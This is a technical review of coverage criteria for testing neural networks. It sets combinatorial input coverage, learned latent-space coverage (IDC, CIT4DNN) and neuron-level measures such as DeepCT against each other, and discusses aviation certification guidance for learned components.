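Cody and colleagues emphasize that accuracy falls steadily as the share of missing upright pairs rises. But these are pairs that the network has learned and the tests leave out, so their absence is an unlikely cause of its errors. Pairs that are new to the network should matter more, and their share stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 95% to 17%. Rotating the digits further both lowers accuracy and makes the images less like the upright ones, so the correlation doesn't show that missing pairs cause errors.

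Comparing images at the same angle gives better evidence, because the angle cannot explain a difference between them. At 45 degrees, the network recognized 49% of the digits without a new pair and only 18% of the others. Some of that difference may come from the mix of digits, since a rotated 0 or 8 is easier to recognize than a rotated 4. Still, the pairs were more informative than the regions alone. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as new if any image there had a new pair, the gap at 45 degrees shrank to 55% against 39%, and at 75 degrees it reversed.

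They also tried using coverage to choose training data. One network trained on 9,000 digits turned by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 digits turned by 0, 15 or 30 degrees. Among 30,000 test digits turned by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, 1,337 had a pair that the first network had not seen, compared with 232 for the second. The second network classified about 85% of the test images correctly, and the first 73%. However, the second had more training images, and a third of the test images were turned by an angle it had trained on, so its advantage may have little to do with coverage.

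Cody and colleagues took the network trained on upright digits and trained it a little further on digits turned by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Using only images with new pairs did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample made the sample less useful. Drawing extra images from the regions where the new pairs occurred did help. Missing combinations may therefore be more useful for choosing which regions to sample than for choosing the exact images to add. Two of the four factors also depend on knowing the digit, so a tester could not compute these pairs for unlabelled images.

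Named factors can also leave out whatever causes the failures. Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the region factor, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or average pixel value. A tester relying on those factors would have seen little difference between upright digits, which the network almost always recognized, and sideways ones, which it mostly got wrong.

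Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that omitting important factors, or including irrelevant ones, makes coverage misleading. In the check they describe, the tester trains a new network for each combination of levels, using data without that combination, then compares the network's performance on test images with and without it. For a network that finds aircraft in satellite images, the resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both the share of its reports that were correct and the share of aircraft it found. The season affected only the share of aircraft found, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. The method can identify irrelevant factors, but it requires many training runs and cannot identify a factor that nobody recorded.

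### Combining perturbations

A tester can alter labelled images by known amounts instead of describing existing images. Each kind of alteration, such as blur or brightness, is a factor, and its severity is the level. The correct answer usually stays the same, so the altered images need no new labels.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses such perturbations to predict how a network will perform on combinations that were not tested. Three perturbations with six severity levels each, including zero, give 216 settings. One setting has no perturbation, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 settings with at most two perturbations and measures the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly in each. It then trains a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this share for the other 125.

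The random forest can account for pairs of perturbations that do more or less damage together than their separate effects imply. If perturbations acted independently, multiplying the accuracies for each one would be enough. A network that is right 90% of the time with one perturbation, 80% with another and 70% with a third would then be right 50.4% of the time with all three.

Arif and colleagues tried the method on digits, small photographs, driving scenes, traffic signs and pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. They report an aggregate error below 7%, with 58% to 83% fewer runs of the network than exhaustive testing. The error was larger in the 27 settings where prediction was hardest, those in which all three perturbations had a severity of at least 3. The predicted average for these settings was off by as much as 10.9 percentage points on one task.

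Arif and colleagues present TestifAI as an alternative to combinatorial coverage. A covering array could cover every pair of severities with 36 tests, each applying all three perturbations, but it would give no estimate for the 180 settings it leaves out. TestifAI estimates these by assuming that single and paired perturbations show most of what happens when three or more combine. Arif and colleagues accept that the estimates may be wrong when this assumption fails, and suggest running a few of the three-way tests as a check.

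An average over many inputs can still hide failures on particular ones. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tracked individual requests to four models that answer questions about images. They altered the images in five ways, including blur and compression, and the questions in five ways, including typing errors and misread characters, each at four strengths. Each of the 1,500 questions had one clean version, 40 versions with a single alteration and 400 with both the image and the question altered, which produced 2.6 million answers across the four models. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" when only the photograph was slightly blurred or only the question was slightly garbled, but answered "brown" when both changes were made.

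Qwen2.5-VL failed at least one of the 400 combined tests on 28.7% of the questions that it had answered correctly in the clean version and in all 40 versions with a single alteration. It failed only about 0.5% of the combined tests themselves. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 25.8% and 0.4%. Chance variation explains little of this, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests. These results are good evidence that testing one feature at a time is not enough.

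It is much weaker evidence for covering arrays. Wan and Wang treated the type and strength of the image alteration, and the type and strength of the text alteration, as four factors, so that 25 tests could cover every pair of levels. They then measured how many of the questions with a combined failure different sets of 25 tests would find:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
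| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering every pair worked better than chance but worse than simply starting with the strongest alterations. Wan and Wang attribute this to failures that depend on all four factors at once. A tester could describe the same tests with two factors, the version of the image and the version of the question. Every failure would then involve just a pair of levels, but covering all pairs would take all 400 tests. The finding from conventional software that a few factors trigger most failures therefore depends on how the tester divides the input into factors.

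### Learning the factors from data

Someone has to record the weather and the distance for each ordinary photograph, whereas perturbations come with names and known severities. The pixels cannot serve as factors instead, because a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 of them and few combinations of pixel values mean anything.

Byun and colleagues therefore let a model find the factors. They rely on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible arrangements of pixels. A position on that surface takes far fewer numbers to describe than a list of pixels does. An encoder, trained on the same kind of data as the network under test, turns each image into *d* such numbers. Byun and colleagues then cut each of the *d* dimensions into *k* ranges that hold equal shares of the training images, which divides the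 whole space into *k*ᵈ cells:

Manifold Combination Coverage = (cells that at least one test reaches) ÷ *k*ᵈ

Two dimensions with ten ranges each give 100 cells. A suite of 30 images that fall into 12 different cells covers 12% of them. A decoder, which turns positions back into images, can show the tester what an image from an empty cell might look like. In their experiments, Byun and colleagues found the criterion roughly as effective as white-box criteria.

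The weakness of this definition is that it requires tests to cover every combination of values across all dimensions. Two dimensions are easy to cover but describe most images poorly, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, calculate that full coverage would require around 10⁸¹ combinations for some of their data. Their measure, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), counts combinations of only a few dimensions at a time, as *t*-way coverage does for named factors.

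### How Input Distribution Coverage works

IDC uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Like an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE learns to compress inputs and rebuild them, but its training also pushes the latent coordinates in each dimension towards a standard normal distribution. IDC can therefore divide the latent space into equally likely parts.

Dola and colleagues explain the procedure with four test images for a network that trained on dSprites, a collection of small black-and-white pictures of squares, ellipses and hearts:

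1. Reject out-of-distribution inputs, meaning those unlike the training data. The detector trains a VAE's encoder a little further on the one image in question. If this greatly improves how well the VAE accounts for the image, the image was unfamiliar. One of the four images is entirely black and drops out here.
2. Encode the remaining images with the VAE. In this example each image becomes a list of ten numbers.
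3. Drop the noise dimensions, which barely respond to changes in the image. Five of the ten go, and the other five respond to the shape's horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and type.
4. Discard any image whose position is too improbable. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to include, here 99.99%, which corresponds to distances between 0.25 and 5.22 from the centre. All three images pass.
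5. Cut each dimension into intervals of equal probability. With four intervals, the boundaries lie at about −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
6. Count the *t*-way combinations of intervals that the images reach, and divide by the number that are possible within the chosen part of the distribution.

With *t* = 1, five dimensions of four intervals each give 20 items to cover. The three images cover 11 of them, or 55%. Dola and colleagues used the VAE's decoder to generate two more images that together cover the other nine.

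Most of their experiments used 20 intervals and *t* = 3. Nine dimensions give 84 sets of three, each with 8,000 combinations, for a total of 672,000, including impossible ones. Each image covers 84 combinations, one from each set, so thousands of tests are enough.

The procedure is slower than the general case for input coverage might suggest. Encoding 10,000 digits with the simplest VAE took less than two seconds, but checking whether they were out of distribution took 8,216 seconds, more than two hours. A faster detector reduced the total time for 10,000 colour photographs from 11,047 seconds to 893.

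### What the IDC experiments found

Dola and colleagues first tested whether IDC depends on the variety of a test suite or just on its size. They used dSprites because its makers generated the images from known values of five features. Starting from a suite with limited variety, they either added images with a new feature value or added about nine times as many images with the old values. In 585 of 750 comparisons, adding images with the new value raised 3-way coverage more. For example, images of the two smallest sizes gave a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

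Rotation was the exception because many of the supposedly new rotations produced pictures that the suite already contained. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and an ellipse after a half turn. These duplicates did not increase IDC, which is arguably correct, since the network under test would receive the same input.

In a second experiment, Dola and colleagues tried to link coverage to failures. They built sequences of 20 test suites, and the correlation between a suite's coverage and the number of its inputs that the network got wrong was between 0.99 and 1. This is weak evidence of a link, because each suite consisted of the previous one plus more images, so neither number could fall. Almost any quantity that grows with the size of a suite would have correlated just as well.

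They then compared IDC with six white-box criteria. They used nine test generation methods to add images to the original test sets for digits, clothing and colour photographs. After removing out-of-distribution images, they measured how much each addition of 1,000 tests raised each score. IDC rose significantly more than neuron coverage, *k*-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and the likelihood version of surprise coverage. It did not rise significantly more than strong neuron activation coverage or the distance version of surprise coverage. IDC rose by less than one point in 5 of 25 cases, compared with 19 for strong neuron activation coverage and 8 for the distance version of surprise coverage.

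A score that rises when new kinds of test are added is more useful than one that doesn't change, but the comparison depends on the settings. Dola and colleagues chose 20 intervals so that the original test sets would leave at least a fifth of the combinations uncovered, which left room for IDC to rise. For surprise coverage, they kept the number of buckets from earlier work. A rise in coverage shows only that the tests are different, not that they expose more faults.

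Their last experiment bears on that point. They used mutants, copies of a network with a fault put in on purpose, and measured what share of the mutants each suite detected:

| Test suite | 3-way coverage | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|
| Digits leaning left | 36% | 100% |
| Digits leaning right | 33% | 93% |
| All digits | 59% | 100% |
| Footwear and bags | 25% | 92% |
| Clothes | 37% | 81% |
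| All clothing images | 57% | 100% |

Dola and colleagues conclude that mutants are a poor measure of a test suite's variety, since a suite with only left-leaning digits detected all of them. This is a fair conclusion, because none of the mutants had a fault tied to a particular feature. But in the same experiment, a suite with 25% coverage detected more mutants than one with 37%, so the extra coverage did not improve detection for these kinds of fault.

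### Generating tests in the latent space

IDC scores an existing test suite, while CIT4DNN, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), reverses the process to create one. It builds a covering array in which each column is a dimension of the VAE's latent space and each entry is an interval in that dimension. For each row, it picks a random point within the intervals, and the decoder turns that point into an image. The resulting suite covers every possible *t*-way combination of these intervals by construction.

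The array does not depend on what the dimensions represent, so a tester can reuse it for any data whose VAE has the same number of dimensions. Swapping the array's columns gives another valid array, which produces a new set of images with almost no extra work.

Covering arrays needed far fewer samples and much less time than random sampling. For digits, CIT4DNN took 15 seconds to generate about 14,600 images that covered all 3-way combinations within the most typical 99% of the distribution. Random sampling needed about 100,000 images and 137 seconds. The difference was much greater for rare images, from the thin outer layer between 99.99% and 99.9999%. CIT4DNN covered that layer with about 16,000 images in 74 seconds, while an hour of random sampling produced 1.5 billion points and covered only 88% of the combinations.

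Rare images are interesting because a network has had little practice with them. As in DeepXplore, Dola and colleagues counted a fault when two networks disagreed about an image. Their counts give these rates of disagreement:

| Data | Typical images | Rare images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 20% |
| Clothing | 24% | 27% |
| Digits in street scenes | 19% | 25% |
| Aircraft on a runway | 13% | 17% |
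| Simulated driving | 6% | 6% |

The rate rose in four of the five cases, most for handwritten digits. It is hard to know how many of these disagreements are real failures, because a decoder can produce a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9, on which two good networks may disagree because there is no right answer. Dola and colleagues checked that their generated images looked realistic, but only for the typical part of the distribution, and ambiguous shapes are more likely to come from the rare part.

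In a comparison with SINVAD, which searches a VAE's latent space for images that networks get wrong, CIT4DNN reached about five times the coverage on typical images and found more faults on two of three data sets. On the third data set, handwritten digits, SINVAD found 842 faults to CIT4DNN's 671, despite SINVAD's much lower coverage. After generating a second image from each row, CIT4DNN had found 1,339. It needed 50 seconds, while SINVAD had run for five hours. CIT4DNN's speed may therefore matter as much as its coverage for finding faults.

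### Factors without names

In dSprites, the five useful dimensions match features that a person can recognize, but in most data the match is less clear. Dola and colleagues accept that a VAE may mix several features in one dimension or spread one feature over several, and they could not find recognizable features in the dimensions they used for clothing. They argue that this does not matter for measuring coverage, since every variation that the VAE has learned falls into some interval. But it makes the result much harder to act on. A camera crew could not tell what to film from "dimension 3 in interval 7 with dimension 8 in interval 2", just as they could not from the number of an idle neuron. The decoder can draw an example, but somebody still has to work out what is special about it.

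The score also depends on which VAE the tester uses. Dola and colleagues compared four VAEs for colour photographs, which had 11, 11, 25 and 63 useful dimensions and gave the same test suites different coverage. They recommend the VAE whose latent coordinates come closest to the assumed bell curve, because such VAEs gave the highest scores and, in their view, the most sensitive measure. However, a higher score may mean only that the encoder spreads the images more evenly. If images spread evenly and independently over 20 intervals in every dimension, 10,000 of them would reach about 71% of all 3-way combinations, whatever the dimensions stood for.

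A VAE can also miss details that matter. To save time on ImageNet, Dola and colleagues shrank the photographs from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 before training the VAE, although the networks under test received the larger versions. Details lost in the smaller images, which for the car maker's pedestrian detector might well include the distant pedestrian, cannot affect the coverage.

A measure learned with a VAE stays the same when developers retrain the network on the same data. But if they add new kinds of image, they will probably need a new VAE, and the old scores will no longer be comparable. Named factors such as "snow" and "night" don't have this problem, because their meanings don't depend on the training data.

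The most serious limitation follows from IDC's first step. If the car maker's training images include no snow, the VAE has no chance to learn what snow looks like, and the detector may well reject snowy test images as out-of-distribution. The tester could then reach full coverage without a single snowy scene. Set difference coverage with weather as a named factor would instead count every combination that involves snow as new to the network. A learned measure can reveal unusual mixtures of what the training data contain, but somebody still has to identify features, such as snow, that the data lack.

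## Keeping the two measures separate and using both

Testers of conventional software usually cover both a program's inputs and its structure. They write tests from a description of what the program should do, then measure structural coverage to find out what those tests missed. If this also works for neural networks, testers don't need to merge the two measures. The car maker would report two figures for its pedestrian detector, one for coverage of input feature combinations and one for neuron coverage.

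### How avionics testers combine them

The arrangement is most formal in aviation. Developers who follow DO-178C, the guidance that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, show that a program meets its requirements and provide confidence that it does nothing else. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) summarizes how engineers derive the tests from the requirements and use structural coverage to help judge whether they have tested enough.

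Neither measure is sufficient by itself. Byun (2022) points out in *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* that a team can implement only half of the requirements and still reach 100% structural coverage, because structural coverage is calculated only from the code that exists. Tests written from the requirements would expose the missing half, but they may never run some parts of the code, and those parts could do something nobody asked for.

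Suppose the tests of a conventional braking program cover every requirement but never run a line that releases the brakes when the outside temperature reads below −40 degrees. A tester can read the line and try to find out why no test runs it. If a requirement mentions such readings, a test is missing. If the line does something necessary that the requirements leave out, a requirement is missing. If the line is left over from an earlier sensor, the engineers can delete it. The coverage figure directs the tester to the line but doesn't show which explanation is right.

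### What an idle neuron means

All three conclusions depend on tracing a line of code to the reason someone wrote it. Cofer notes that no code in a learned component can be traced to a requirement this way.

If a neuron stays idle, the tests have left some state of the network untried, and in that sense a test is missing. But the tester can't tell from the neuron's weights what that test should contain. A program such as DeepXplore can search for an image that activates the neuron, but the image it finds may be one that no camera would take. The tester also can't use an idle neuron to identify a missing requirement, because nobody assigned the neuron a function to compare with the requirements.

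A neuron that stays idle through 12 tests may respond to the thirteenth, so an idle neuron is not the same as dead code. A tester can prove that a neuron is useless only in special cases. For example, suppose a first-layer neuron has weights of 1 and −2 and a constant of −1, and its inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1. Its sum can never exceed 0, so its activation is always 0 and the engineers can safely remove it. Removing an idle neuron without such a proof may change the network's answers on the kinds of input that the tests left out.

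In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer doubt structural coverage for a different reason. They argue that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100%. This is true of coverage of the program's code, and of neuron coverage with a low enough threshold. It is not true of white-box criteria in general, as the low neuron coverage in the *DeepXplore* experiment showed.

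Activations may be more useful for monitoring a network in operation than for judging its tests. In a 2022 talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer explained that unintended behaviour in conventional software can be traced to specific lines of code, whereas in machine learning it may emerge from the training data. An unfamiliar input may then produce new activations and a dangerous output. Cofer's 2020 presentation lists unusual activation patterns among the warning signs that a runtime monitor could look for.

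The same presentation describes a network that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera. To imitate an unsafe component, Cofer's team trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, while monitors using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors kept the aircraft safe. An engineer who had listed time of day as a factor would have seen before the run that the training data had no afternoon images. For neural networks, input coverage therefore keeps most of the role that requirements-based testing has in avionics, but white-box coverage loses much of its diagnostic value.

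### A comparison on nine networks

Byun and colleagues compared the two kinds of coverage on nine networks. They trained three designs, with 44,000 to 967,000 parameters, on each of three tasks: recognizing the digits in MNIST, classifying the photographs in CIFAR-10, and predicting steering angles from dashboard images published by the online school Udacity.

For each task they assembled a pool of between 55,000 and 90,500 test images. They went through the pool in a random order, the same one for every criterion, and kept an image only if it raised the coverage score. Selection stopped at 10,000 images. Manifold Combination Coverage, which counts cells of a learned latent space, represented input coverage. They then judged the resulting test suites by three yardsticks:

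- *Revealing failures:* the share of tests on which the network is wrong.
- *Balance:* how closely the mix of labels in the suite matches the mix in the training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
- *Usefulness for retraining:* how well the network performs after further training with 1,000 of the selected images added to its training data.

For the first yardstick, the following table averages the results over the three networks for each task, using one setting of each criterion:

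| Selection method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Udacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Manifold Combination Coverage | 7% | 11% | 51% |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 24% | 15% | – |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 20 | 7% | 9% | 21% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 4% | 3% | 24% |
| Least certain answers first | 38% | 35% | 67% |

(The random figure for CIFAR-10 leaves out one network, for which the published value is an evident misprint. The distance version of surprise coverage does not apply to steering angles.)

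Input coverage tripled the share of failures on the driving images but did not help on the other two tasks. Byun and colleagues link this gain to the Udacity pool, which came from different circumstances than the training images, so criteria that favour novelty did better. This is realistic, because a car maker also has to test its detector on roads it didn't film for training. But the three driving networks share this one data set, so their results do not confirm the gain independently.

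The figures below the random ones may be too low, because selection ended early when no remaining image could raise a score, and the table apparently still counts failures as a share of 10,000. Byun and colleagues' graphs, which compare suites of equal size, show most criteria ahead of random selection, but they conclude that on MNIST and CIFAR-10 no criterion based purely on the network's structure was meaningfully better than chance. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to their description of the models, the smallest CIFAR-10 network got 31% of its test images wrong, yet it got only 11% wrong in a random suite from a pool that included deliberately corrupted images.

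The method in the last row of the table doesn't use coverage. Byun and colleagues selected the images on which the network was least certain of its answer, and this revealed more failures than any coverage criterion did. Adding a coverage requirement made the method worse. They still see a use for coverage, because selecting the least certain cases works only when the tester has more images than the budget allows, and it doesn't measure how thorough the resulting suite is.

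Input coverage scored higher on balance, the second yardstick, where random suites left room for improvement. Random suites already scored about 0.98 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose pools had equal numbers of each class. On Udacity, random suites scored 0.64, white-box criteria between 0.65 and 0.76, and Manifold Combination Coverage between 0.76 and 0.81. Part of this advantage may come from how the criterion is defined, because a suite that spreads evenly over its equally filled ranges will tend to resemble the training data. Balance is also measured only from labels, so a suite with the right mix of steering angles could still contain only images taken on sunny days.

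Retraining worked slightly better with the white-box criteria, but no criterion was consistently the best. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the choice of criterion changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Misprints make some of the Udacity results unreadable. The largest readable effect was for the ResNet design, whose average steering error after retraining was 0.057 with random images, 0.049 to 0.052 with input coverage, and 0.045 to 0.049 with white-box coverage.

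Byun and colleagues conclude that the benefits of black-box coverage complement those of white-box criteria, and suggest that combining both with the uncertainty method may produce suites that are good in every respect. The results fit this view, since each kind of coverage did better on a different metric. But every suite in the experiment used a single coverage criterion. Showing that the measures complement each other would require comparing suites that satisfy both with suites of the same size that satisfy only one.

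The storage needed for white-box coverage also limited the experiment, so Byun and colleagues measured some criteria only on the last layers of the two larger network designs.

### Access, timing and retraining

One practical reason to keep the measures separate is that different people may be able to measure them. If the car maker buys its detector from a supplier, the supplier can measure white-box coverage, while the car maker knows the roads and weather in which the detector will be used. A single combined score would require one of them to have both the network's activations and the list of factors. The car maker may still need the supplier's help with some kinds of input coverage, because set difference coverage requires the training data and a learned latent space requires data of the same kind.

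The measures also become available at different times. Byun and colleagues divide machine learning projects into nine stages, from setting requirements through data collection, labelling and training to monitoring the deployed model. They see uses for coverage in collecting and labelling test data, evaluating the model and monitoring it. Testers need a trained network to measure white-box coverage, but they can measure input coverage as soon as they have images, so they can find gaps while the camera crew is still filming, when filling them is cheaper than after the network is finished.

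Retraining a network can change its white-box scores but not its test suite's input coverage when that is measured with named factors. A team that retrains its network every day can compare every version on the same test suite, but neuron 12 may respond to something quite different from one day to the next. A sensible compromise is to track input coverage throughout development and measure white-box coverage on the versions that might be released.

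However, because retraining cannot change the input coverage score, the score doesn't show what retraining did. Suppose the new version of the detector treats wet and dry clothing differently. The old suite still covers every pair of listed factors, although it may contain no wet clothing. Only a measure that depends on the network could reflect the change.

### Aviation guidance for learned components

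Regulators are now deciding what should replace DO-178C's methods for learned components. Their guidance so far emphasizes inputs and data much more than neurons.

In Europe, the central idea is learning assurance, which means planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to define how complete and accurate their data must be, to evaluate the model on independent data that reflect its operating conditions, and to put a numerical bound on how much worse it may do on new inputs.

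The US Federal Aviation Administration has described six characteristics of a trained model to industry. Five of them are its precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended domain, its expected error, confidence in its output, and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The sixth is data completeness, which means the modelling data must cover the domain of valid input values. This is a form of input coverage, although the description doesn't specify how many values to combine at a time.

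In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) list coverage among the evidence for certification, such as how well the model's input space and the data cover the requirements. They define an operational design domain as the range of inputs or conditions for which designers intend a component to work, and note that a set of parameters can describe it. In combinatorial testing, those parameters could serve as factors and their ranges as levels.

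Collins Aerospace has already taken a small neural network, which recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, through part of this process. The company agreed with the FAA on how to show that the network complies with the rules. The evidence Bezzecchi and colleagues describe consists of the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and test results showing that it meets its requirements. Because the pilot makes the final decision, the case gives little indication of what regulators would want for a network that can cause an accident by itself.

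A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a common standard for both sides of the Atlantic and aims to publish it in June 2026. The first issue of *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in operation. The standard will not apply to aviation's two most critical software levels, A and B. This postpones the hardest question about structural coverage, because DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A. Level C needs just statement coverage, which a single input to a network can satisfy.

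The European rules are still unfinished. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not responded to them by September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on how to define the operational design domain and trace it through to the network. This matters for input coverage because a developer may have to show that the data are complete before anybody has settled which factors they should cover.

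### When the two numbers disagree

A tester who reports both measures still needs a way to compare test suites and decide when to stop. Suppose one test suite for the pedestrian detector covers all 53 pairs of levels and 40% of the sections in *k*-multisection coverage, while another of the same size covers 45 pairs and 55% of the sections. These figures don't show which suite is better. They also don't show when to stop, because a tester who has covered every pair may be able to keep raising white-box coverage indefinitely with images that no camera would produce.

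A defender of separate measures can answer that avionics engineers write the tests that the requirements call for and then investigate any gap in structural coverage, without weighing one score against the other. The car maker could work in the same order. If a pair such as snow and night is missing, it adds a test, regardless of neuron coverage. Once every pair is present, it searches its unlabelled road images for ones that activate the idle neurons or reach the empty sections. If many of these images show wet umbrellas, the list of factors was incomplete and the engineers extend it. If only artificial images fill the gap, they record that and move on.

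Checking the training data could help the car maker decide what to do next. *Testing Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems* (2025), a review, calls this "Data-Box" testing and describes it as a bridge between black-box and white-box methods. If wet umbrellas are also rare in the training data, the car maker probably needs to collect more images and retrain the network as well as extend the tests.

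This reply gives a procedure and explains why the second suite's higher white-box score would not make up for its eight missing pairs. The procedure is weakest in its search for a common feature, because the images that activate a neuron may have nothing recognizable in common, whereas an engineer can read the condition that makes a line of code run. The procedure is worth the effort only if the search regularly finds factors that the engineers had missed, and the nine-network comparison did not test whether it does.

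## Writing both measures as one combinatorial definition

Neuron coverage counts single neurons, while *t*-way coverage counts combinations of levels, which is partly why a tester has to interpret the two scores separately. But a tester can also treat each neuron as a factor with two levels, "active" and "inactive". The tester can then count combinations of neuron states in the same way as combinations of weather and time of day, so one formula gives both scores.

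Writing both measures as one definition could help researchers compare their results, which is hard when they define coverage in different ways. Guo and colleagues describe studies of coverage-guided testing as methodologically fragmented.

### Neurons as factors

Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, apply one method to both input coverage and neuron coverage. For inputs, they describe road scenes by weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and direction (straight or curvy). Their table has a cell for every pair of values from different categories, which makes 9 + 6 + 6 = 21 cells, and they mark each cell that some image fills. An image of a straight stone road in the sun and one of a curvy tarmac road in the rain together fill six cells. An image of a curvy mud road under cloud would fill three more.

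They draw up the same kind of table for a layer of the network, with neurons as the factors. For a layer of *c* neurons, taken *t* at a time, it has

C(*c*, *t*) × 2ᵗ cells

where C(*c*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* neurons out of *c*. Cheng and colleagues argue that neurons near the output detect high-level features, so a combination of active neurons also describes a kind of scene, one that no engineer had to name. They still report two scores, one for each table.

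Both tables later became part of a toolkit for safety engineers. *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) demonstrates the input table on a motorway near Munich, using five factors that have 57 pairs of levels. Six photographs contain 32 of these pairs. A solver proposes the next scene to film. The scene is a cloudy night on the inner lane in a dry right-hand bend, and it would add seven more pairs. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (2020) describes the neuron table in the same toolkit, for a layer that the tester selects.

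### DeepCT's three measures

DeepCT develops the neuron side in more detail. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced its measures, and *DeepCT* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2019) gave a revised account of them. DeepCT counts a neuron as active when its output is above zero, and combines only neurons in the same layer. These neurons are not directly connected, but together they determine what the next layer does.

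Ma and colleagues explain the measures with a layer of four neurons and four tests, where 1 means active and 0 inactive:

| | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Test 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Test 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer has six pairs of neurons, and each pair has four combinations of states, for a total of 24. In these tests n₁ and n₃ are always in the same state, and so are n₂ and n₄, so each of these two pairs shows only two of its four combinations. The other four pairs show all of theirs. DeepCT can score this in three ways:

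- *Sparse coverage* is the share of neuron pairs that show all four combinations, here 4/6, or 67%.
- *Dense coverage* is the share of all combinations that appear in some test, here 20/24, or 83%.
- *(p, t)-completeness* is the share of sets of *t* neurons that show at least a proportion *p* of their combinations. With *t* = 2, it is 100% for *p* = 0.5 and 67% for *p* = 1, where it equals sparse coverage.

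Two more tests, with states 0011 and 1100, would bring all three scores to 100%.

Testers of conventional software already had the same three measures for inputs. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, call the first two simple and total *t*-way coverage. Dense coverage is therefore *t*-way coverage with neurons as the factors. The input measures originated in work on spacecraft software, whose engineers had written over 7,000 tests without trying to cover combinations. One such test suite covered all the combinations of values for 82% of the pairs of input variables, and at least three quarters of the combinations for about 98% of the pairs.

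### Generating tests with DeepCT

DeepCT also uses the table of missing combinations to generate tests. It starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and works through the layers in order:

1. List the combinations of neuron states in the layer that no test has reached.
2. Pick one at random, and use linear programming to look for the smallest change to the image that produces it. (Once the state of every neuron is fixed, a ReLU network is a set of linear equations, which such a solver can handle.)
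3. Cross off every combination that the new image reaches, including any it reaches by chance.
4. Check whether the network now gives a different answer. If it does, the new image is an adversarial example.
5. Repeat until no combinations are left or the time runs out, then go on to the next layer.

Ma and colleagues tried this on two networks that read MNIST digits, one with three hidden layers and one with five. They first gave random testing a chance. For each of 1,000 digits, they made 10,000 noisy copies by changing every pixel by up to 15% of its range. This produced adversarial examples for 266 of the digits on at least one network. They set those digits aside, drew 50 of the remaining 734 at random and ran DeepCT on them with *t* = 2. The table gives averages per digit, with coverage measured over all hidden layers:

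| Network | Method | Sparse coverage | Dense coverage | Tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Random noise | 2% | 35% | 10,000 | 0% |
| | DeepCT, layer 1 | 60% | 82% | 4,073 | 0.3% |
| | DeepCT, layers 1–2 | 77% | 92% | 6,768 | 2.2% |
| | DeepCT, layers 1–3 | 94% | 98% | 8,032 | 9.9% |
| Five layers | Random noise | 1% | 33% | 10,000 | 0% |
| | DeepCT, layer 1 | 47% | 75% | 8,547 | 1.9% |
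| | DeepCT, layers 1–3 | 97% | 99% | 13,129 | 8.8% |
| | DeepCT, layers 1–5 | 98% | 99% | 13,351 | 10.0% |

DeepCT found adversarial examples for all 50 digits on both networks. Random noise has zeros in the last column because Ma and colleagues had removed every digit on which it succeeded. Most of the dense coverage of random noise comes from a single image, which puts each pair of neurons into one of its four combinations and so scores 25% by itself. The 10,000 noisy copies added only 8 to 10 percentage points.

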